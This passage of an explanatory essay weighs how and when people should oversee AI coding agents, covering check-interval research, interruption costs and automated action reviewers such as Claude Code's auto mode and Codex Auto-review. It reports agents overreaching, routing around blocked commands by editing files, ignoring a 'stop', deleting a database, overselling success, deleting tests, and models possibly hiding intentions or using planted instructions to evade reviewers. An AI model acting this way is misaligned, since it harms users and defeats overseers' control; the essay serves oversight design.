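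The researchers also estimated how often an agent would have to stop if it asked before actions that are hard to undo. In 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, their system would have asked for approval at 1,904 of 8,761 tool calls, or about 1.6 times per run. A simpler rule that let the agent read freely but required approval for any change would have stopped it 1,895 times, so the system's finer classification of actions didn't reduce the number of prompts. But in other runs with planted attacks, the system would have stopped all 29 of the attack actions that the researchers could identify, while the simpler rule would have stopped 18. The system caught the other 11 because it treated web requests as a possible way to leak data.

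A coding agent may need fewer of these stops, since its edits are usually easy to reverse. In the migration, the release of the new code most needs approval in advance.

### Choosing checks for a particular task

The interval formula treats every step as equally risky. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets the risk and the costs vary from step to step.

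The researchers began by watching eight people use three commercial agents for tasks such as booking travel, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and playing a cooking game. Participants usually checked the final result and, if it was wrong, went through the agent's history from the beginning until they found the first wrong step. They then told the agent how to correct that step and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check.

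The method calculates the expected time to finish a task from the last step that the user has verified. For each possible next check, it adds up:

1. the time the user needs to confirm the result at that check;
2. if every step since the last check was right, the expected time to finish from there;
3. if something went wrong, the time to find the first error, correct it and redo the work, plus the expected time to finish from the last correct step.

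The method weights the last two by their probabilities and considers each step where the first error might have occurred. Calculating the expected time to finish means making the same choice again for the remaining steps. The method therefore uses dynamic programming. It starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards, saving each answer to use in the calculations for earlier steps.

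In a five-step example, the agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two steps right, 90% for the third and 85% for each of the last two. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. If the user last checked after step 1, the best times for the next checks are after steps 2, 3 and 5.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played the cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the calculated checks and once with a check only at the end. The extra checks reduced the average time from 265 seconds to 229 (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 people (81%) said they preferred having them.

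Checks along the way cut total time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. Every run in this comparison contained a planted error. Extra checks would only add time to a run without one, so the average saving in ordinary use would be smaller.

The participant spent about 78% of the measured time waiting while the agent worked. A developer who does something else during a run loses less time when the agent has to redo its work, but has to switch tasks for every check.

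The method also assumes that users recognise every error they look at. That was mostly true of the planted errors, such as a wrong ingredient in the cooking game. But the eight participants in the first study still failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials. Some had noticed an unexpected result but thought the agent would fix it later. The assumption is much too optimistic for drift in a large codebase.

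The agents in the study were also less reliable than today's. Zhou and colleagues set the agents' success rate at about 90% per step, in line with benchmark results for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. In their simulation of a 16-step image-editing task, the method places a check after nearly every step when the agent gets 70% of steps right, but only one check, at the end, when it gets 99% right. For a short task with a current agent, checking at the end may therefore be the right choice, as long as the agent does nothing irreversible.

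Early errors do the most damage because more work depends on them, which suggests checking more often at the start. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, reach the same conclusion for a different reason. They assume that the reviewer reads everything produced so far at each check, so later checks take longer, and they prove that the gaps between checks should then stay the same or grow as the work goes on. If every check took the same time, roughly equal gaps would be best.

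In one experiment, an agent built ten web pages in ten stages each. With three reviews per page, average quality was 7.74 out of 10 when the reviews came after stages 1, 3 and 6, and 7.56 when they came after stages 2, 5 and 8. That difference is too small to mean much with only ten pages. The average fell to 6.58 when the reviews were left until stages 7, 8 and 9, and to 4.36 with no reviews. Language models played the reviewers, so the experiment doesn't show how people would cope with frequent checks.

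### Stopping at a good moment

A check takes longer than the reading alone, because the user also has to leave other work, remember what the agent was doing, and find their place again afterwards.

The time users lose switching tasks at each stop is the main reason not to check constantly. If users read only what is new, they read the same number of steps in total however often the agent stops. Reading time then doesn't affect the best interval, and only the fixed switching time per stop does. If switching took no time, the best policy would be to check every step.

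Psychologists measure one effect of switching tasks as resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and a person's first action on the original task. According to one theory, described by Katidioti et al. (2014), people's memory of what they were trying to do starts to fade when they are interrupted, and they need time to recover it. Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009) reports an experiment at Cardiff University in which a five-second interruption was enough to slow people down on the next step of a simple computer task.

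The timing of an interruption matters too. *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2006) summarises earlier experiments that compared interrupting people at random moments with interrupting them between two parts of a task. People interrupted at random took up to 30% longer to resume and made up to twice as many errors. The usual explanation is that people have less to keep in mind when they have just finished part of a task.

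Some boundaries between subtasks are better places to interrupt than others. Iqbal and Bailey interrupted 12 people at different boundaries while they edited videos, planned routes and corrected documents. They could predict reasonably well how long people took to resume from how major the boundary was, how much people had to remember across it, and how hard the next part was.

It is less clear that this works in real offices. *Resumption Lag at Interruptible Timing might not be short in Actual Environment* looked at moments when office workers switched between applications, which laboratory studies had found to be good times to interrupt. The workers took longer to resume at those moments. Someone between tasks may be in no hurry to start the next one, so a long lag doesn't necessarily mean the interruption was disruptive.

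Time may also be the wrong measure. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people answered emails, with and without a supervisor who interrupted them every two minutes. Excluding the time spent on interruptions, they finished in about 20.5 minutes when interrupted and 22.8 when left alone. The interrupted workers made no more errors and wrote slightly shorter emails, but they reported more stress, frustration and time pressure after only 20 minutes. A product team that measured only speed and errors would miss these effects.

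These studies concern breaks in the person's own work, but an agent's work has natural breaks too. A developer can judge a finished set of billing files more easily than a half-edited one. The two kinds of break rarely coincide, but an agent can stop at the end of a stage and wait until its user finishes a paragraph or comes out of a meeting, since pausing it does little harm.

*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes that the agent and user agree before the work starts on which milestones and ambiguities deserve a check. In a literature review, the agent might check in after finishing an outline and when it finds relevant papers that haven't been formally published. The checks should be infrequent and easy to answer, because the people in the study wanted control without constantly managing the agent.

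For the migration, the developer might ask the agent to stop when it has finished the billing files or needs to change anything outside them. The agent would then stop before its first edit to the shared helper, at step 12. None of the intervals in the table above would have stopped the agent there.

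## What can do the work of a removed pause?

Even a well-timed pause needs someone there to respond. To do without that person, developers have mostly turned to automated reviewers, which check the agent's next action and can do so better than a hurried person. But checking the next action is only one of the six things a pause can provide, so a product that removes the pause needs another way to provide the other five.

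### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode treats tool calls in three ways, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026:

- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without review. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written.
- Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them later.
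- A reviewing model checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the results because a file or web page may contain instructions planted by an attacker. The reviewer did worse in tests when it had this material. But without it, the reviewer sometimes can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer doesn't know whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up.

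The reviewer has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover irreversible destruction, sending data outside, weakening security, and changing things that other people rely on. The reviewer also checks whether the user authorised the action, and it treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of them.

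When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. If the reviewer keeps blocking actions, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the run if a script started it and nobody is available to ask.

### How often auto mode is wrong

The review starts with a quick yes-or-no check that errs on the side of blocking, and the model then reasons more carefully about whatever the check flagged. Anthropic's March tests used 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

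| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The careful stage removes most of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Anthropic could therefore have chosen a lower miss rate, but that would have blocked more good work.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for this kind of action could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test left out any overreach that nobody noticed.

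In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The person who gave an instruction can more easily judge what it permits. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

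In the August experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while testers caught 13.6% of the same commands. Auto mode's rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Those six were about 5% of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so requiring a tester's approval as well would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

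These commands were clearly dangerous, so the 89% probably overstates how well auto mode handles subtler cases. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks designed to get past it. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository was public.

Auto mode also looked safer in real use. Among the flagged sessions described earlier, 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. The gap held at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

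The comparison doesn't show how common serious harm was across all sessions, because Anthropic doesn't say what share it flagged in each mode. Suppose it flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions but 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have appeared in about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions per 10,000, making auto mode look slightly worse. Users also chose their own mode at the time, so the two groups may have done different work. All of them had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

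The grading is also open to doubt, because the model that graded the sessions had to judge whether the user had asked for an action, which is the judgement that auto mode's reviewer most often got wrong in March. A grader with the same weakness would count some of the harmful actions that the reviewer let through as requested, and auto mode would look safer than it was. The planted commands are better evidence, because the testers and the reviewer were given the same ones.

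### Can a check on single actions catch drift?

Auto mode would not have stopped the library migration at step 12, because every file the agent edited was inside the project. Anthropic leaves these edits for the user to inspect afterwards, so the pause at the end of the turn matters more.

This gap can let through more than drift. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test that used deliberately ambiguous permissions. When agents lacked the command they expected, they often got the same result by editing files. The reviewer never examined 93 such edits, 36.8% of all the actions that changed anything. The share may be lower in ordinary work.

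The reviewer has the user's messages and the earlier tool calls, so it could detect a wrong direction in the actions it examines, and it sometimes seems to. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) quotes an engineer at Gusto who says auto mode stopped his agent when it was "drifting from what I'd originally asked". This account is plausible, though it comes from one customer and appears on Anthropic's own site. But the reviewer mainly checks for dangerous actions, so it will probably detect drift only once the drift leads to one. An agent can do a lot of harmless but unwanted work before then.

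Limiting which files the agent can edit without asking would have caught the migration earlier. Claude Code lets users write rules for particular file paths, and these apply before the reviewer does. A rule to ask before any edit outside the billing folder would have stopped the agent at its first edit to the helper. That edit may have been necessary, but the developer's judgement is useful in deciding whether it was.

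Another option is to review the finished work as a whole. OpenAI has trained a code-review model that can access the whole codebase and run the code, and it checks every pull request inside the company. Such a reviewer sees all the changes together, so it is more likely to notice that an agent given a billing task rewrote the login code, provided it knows what the task was. However, the review comes too late to prevent any irreversible actions the agent took during the task.

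### OpenAI's Auto-review

The Codex agent normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain folders but can't use the network. In Auto-review mode, a second agent decides whether the first may do something outside the sandbox.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. With manual approval, it would have stopped for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

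OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, describes several differences from auto mode.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or that otherwise need approval |
| What the reviewer sees | User messages, tool calls and some facts about the repository | User messages, tool calls, tool results and the agent's visible messages |
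| After repeated refusals | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Ends the turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Overreach caught in the company's own test | 83% of 52 real actions | 90.3% of artificial cases |

The catch rates in the last row aren't comparable, because artificial cases may be easier to recognise. OpenAI also reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This shows that Auto-review rarely blocks requests users would approve, but not that its approvals were right, since some users may have approved requests without reading them.

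Auto-review sees tool results, so it can check whether the agent really found "job abc123" in a list, but instructions planted in those results can reach it too. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, such attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models without it, so auto mode's reviewer had few attacks left to stop. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

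A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer checks the retry too and may refuse it again. The user's approval leaves a clearer record of a human decision than a broad "always allow" rule does.

Auto-review also misses drift, because it never examines routine work inside the sandbox. In the migration, the agent would normally be able to edit the whole project. If the developer let it write only to the billing folder, the edit to the helper would go to the reviewer. But the reviewer looks mainly for serious or irreversible harm, so it might well approve the edit. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox or make a harmful request look harmless.

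### Plans and questions

Plan approval gives users a chance to say what they want, which no automated reviewer can do for them. Users reject 39% of plans, so many do take that chance. In the migration, though, the agent found the helper only after the developer had approved the plan. A product could partly fix this by restricting the agent to the files listed in the plan and asking the user before it goes beyond them.

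An agent can also ask when something is unclear. Wang and colleagues cite research in which answering an agent's questions improved its success on underspecified tasks by up to 74%. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of Claude Code and other uses of its models, had a model classify the reasons Claude stopped. Claude stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get approval before an action in 11%.

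The studies disagree about whether agents ask for clarification more often than users interrupt them. Anthropic found that Claude Code did, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted in 4.5% of turns, while the agent asked a clarifying question in about 3%.

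The studies covered different users and periods, and may have counted questions differently. If the 3% figure is closer to ordinary use, agents ask questions too rarely to replace many pauses. Anthropic acknowledges that the questions may also come at the wrong moments. An agent also won't ask about a problem it hasn't detected.

### Do experienced users supervise better?

People can also interrupt an agent that doesn't stop by itself. In Anthropic's study, new Claude Code users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

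Anthropic infers that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users may be better at judging when to pay attention.

Other explanations fit too. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks that need more input, as Anthropic notes. If the agent's turns are longer for these users, they also have more time to interrupt each one. The study included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have worked differently from others from the start.

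Users often interrupted the agent for reasons other than correcting it. In 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Sometimes users had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

To tell whether experienced users supervise better, a researcher would need to know how many turns went wrong, how many of those the user interrupted, and how long after the first mistake they did so. An interruption rate of 9% could be good if 10% of turns needed interrupting, or poor if 40% did.

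The SWE-chat data suggest that developers mostly correct the agent after it finishes its turn. Users corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, about ten times as often as they interrupted it. The median turn lasted only about 20 seconds, so they usually lost little by waiting. But one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or longer, and a user who waits that long may have a great deal to undo.

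These were early adopters working on public code, and a model classified their responses. Still, the result suggests that most correction happens at the end of a turn, the pause that Ralph loops and goal commands remove.

People who often correct an agent can still miss problems. In Baumann and colleagues' study, users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they shared the work. Yet an automated scan found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the nearly all-agent commits, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code themselves. The kinds of code may have differed, but the results suggest that users complain about problems they can see and miss weaknesses they would have to look for.

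Interrupting an agent also requires a working control. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that users of five couldn't easily intervene between sending a request and receiving the result. Summer Yue could type "stop" to her agent, but it kept deleting emails.

### Limits, undo and summaries

Step and spending limits can stop a run even if nobody has noticed a problem. Yet 12 of the 30 agents in the Index either didn't show users how much they had used or warned them only when they reached a limit. Auto mode's cap on blocked actions is more selective, because it stops only runs that are repeatedly blocked. A 25-step limit would stop the migration, but auto mode's cap wouldn't, since none of the edits to the login code would be blocked.

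Undo makes mistakes less harmful when people catch them late, but it doesn't help people catch them. Developers in the SWE-chat data already discard a lot of agents' work. Only 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in a commit, mainly because developers chose not to keep the rest.

Some actions remain irreversible. Anthropic estimates that these make up only 0.8% of the tool calls on its public service for developers, based on a model's judgement of each call. But if each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action.

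A periodic summary lets a user follow the work without stopping it. But if the agent writes the summary, the user learns only what the agent mentions. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by Transluce, an AI research organisation, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Omissions such as the deleted tests described earlier may be more common, and are harder to find.

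Software could instead build the summary from the record of tool calls. It might list the changed files by folder, along with any deleted tests and refused actions. In the migration, a notice at step 15 that the agent had edited files outside billing would be more useful than a fluent account of its progress. But nobody has to read the summary, and the agent keeps working in the meantime.

The table gives a rough judgement of what each substitute supplies. "Some" usually means the substitute works only under certain conditions, such as when the user is watching or the agent notices that something is unclear.

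| Substitute | Check on next action | View of direction | Fresh statement of intent | Limit on errors | Informed supervisor | Record of who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer | Good, for actions it reviews | Little | None | Some | None | Some |
| Plan approval | None | Some, before work starts | Good | None | Some | Good, for the plan |
| Agent's questions | Some | Some | Good | Some | Some | Good |
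| User interruption | Some | Some | Good | Some | Some | Some |
| Step or spending limit | None | Some | Some | Good | Some | None |
| Undo | None | None | None | Good, if reversible | None | None |
| Periodic summary | None | Good, if accurate | None | None | Good, if read | None |

Software is best at checking actions and limiting damage, but only a person can provide a fresh statement of intent. A sensible setup for the migration would combine an automated reviewer for shell commands, a boundary around the billing folder, a step limit, and a list of changed files for the developer to read whenever the agent stops.

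### How much control do users get?

Researchers have proposed many ways for users to set such boundaries. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 proposals with five commercial agents. In some proposals, users write rules in ordinary language or choose from options such as "always", "once" and "never". In others, users write precise rules or programs. In still others, a model predicts what users would allow.

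The proposals have three aims: to demand little effort from users, to express rules precisely, and to enforce them with ordinary software that behaves the same way every time. Every proposal pursued at least one, but none fully achieved all three. An instruction in ordinary language is easy to write, for example, but a model usually has to interpret it and may get it wrong. In simulations with Yan's system, which uses a model to match tools to users' rules, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered.

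The commercial agents tended either to ask users to approve a great deal or to let a model decide with little explanation. The Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting sometimes did both. With that setting on, Claude created an email draft without asking and, when questioned, replied that it had inferred permission from the request. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for its remote browser. Michael and Roesner tested these products in May and June 2026, and some have probably changed since.

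Users also need a way to take permission back. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly allowed this. Michael and Roesner couldn't find a way within the Claude Cowork app to revoke an old session's access to files. Wang and colleagues describe how "always allow" clicks gradually widen what an agent may do, with nothing to narrow it again. They trace the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to settings that gave the agent too much access during development.

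It also matters whether a reviewer blocks a suspicious action or passes it to the user. In Yan's simulated day, participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions the model passed to them. Blocking everything the model passed on would have stopped all seven overreaching actions, along with three of the 11 actions the tasks required. Auto mode usually blocks first and lets the agent try another approach, so it depends less on the user's quick click.

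### Should products add friction?

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate friction, steps that slow users down and make them think, at important points in an agent's work. They also want displays that help users catch up with what the agent has done. They suggest that employers rotate supervisors and train them to recognise fatigue. They argue that people don't easily switch from quick judgements to careful ones in the middle of a task, so the product has to help them switch.

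The best evidence that extra effort can replace a removed pause comes from studies that didn't involve AI agents. People in a flight simulator caught more faults after ten minutes of manual work, and small hurdles improved people's decisions about installing software. These were controlled experiments, but none tested whether developers would catch more drift over months of using a coding agent. Extra effort can also backfire. In Yan's study, participants who wrote their own rules had to think more in advance, but they stopped less overreach than those who decided on every action.

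Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. Its evidence is that users caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, and that experienced users moved away from approving each action. Trębacz and colleagues found similar behaviour at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of Codex users had allowed every command beginning with "python". One user's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself without restrictions.

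This evidence comes directly from people using agents, although both companies benefit from longer runs. It shows that frequent, routine prompts work badly, but it doesn't show that a few demanding ones would also work badly. Mitchell and colleagues also criticise repeated approvals, so the two sides mostly disagree about whether to replace them with something more demanding.

Some of Anthropic's customers already keep the pause for certain tasks. At Nuro, an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding switches it off when the agent reviews a colleague's work, so he can read each review before it goes out. The Gusto engineer checks every tool call by hand when his agent works on live systems. An engineering manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode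 than under the old default, which may leave users more patience for the pauses they choose to keep.

Companies could test whether such stops work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends occasionally showing reviewers a harmless but clearly wrong proposal, and blocking it before it can take effect. If reviewers approve it, the agent has more autonomy in practice than company policy describes. A company could also give half its developers an ordinary permission prompt, ask the other half to select which files a change should touch, and compare how many planted mistakes each group catches after a month, when the new prompt is familiar.
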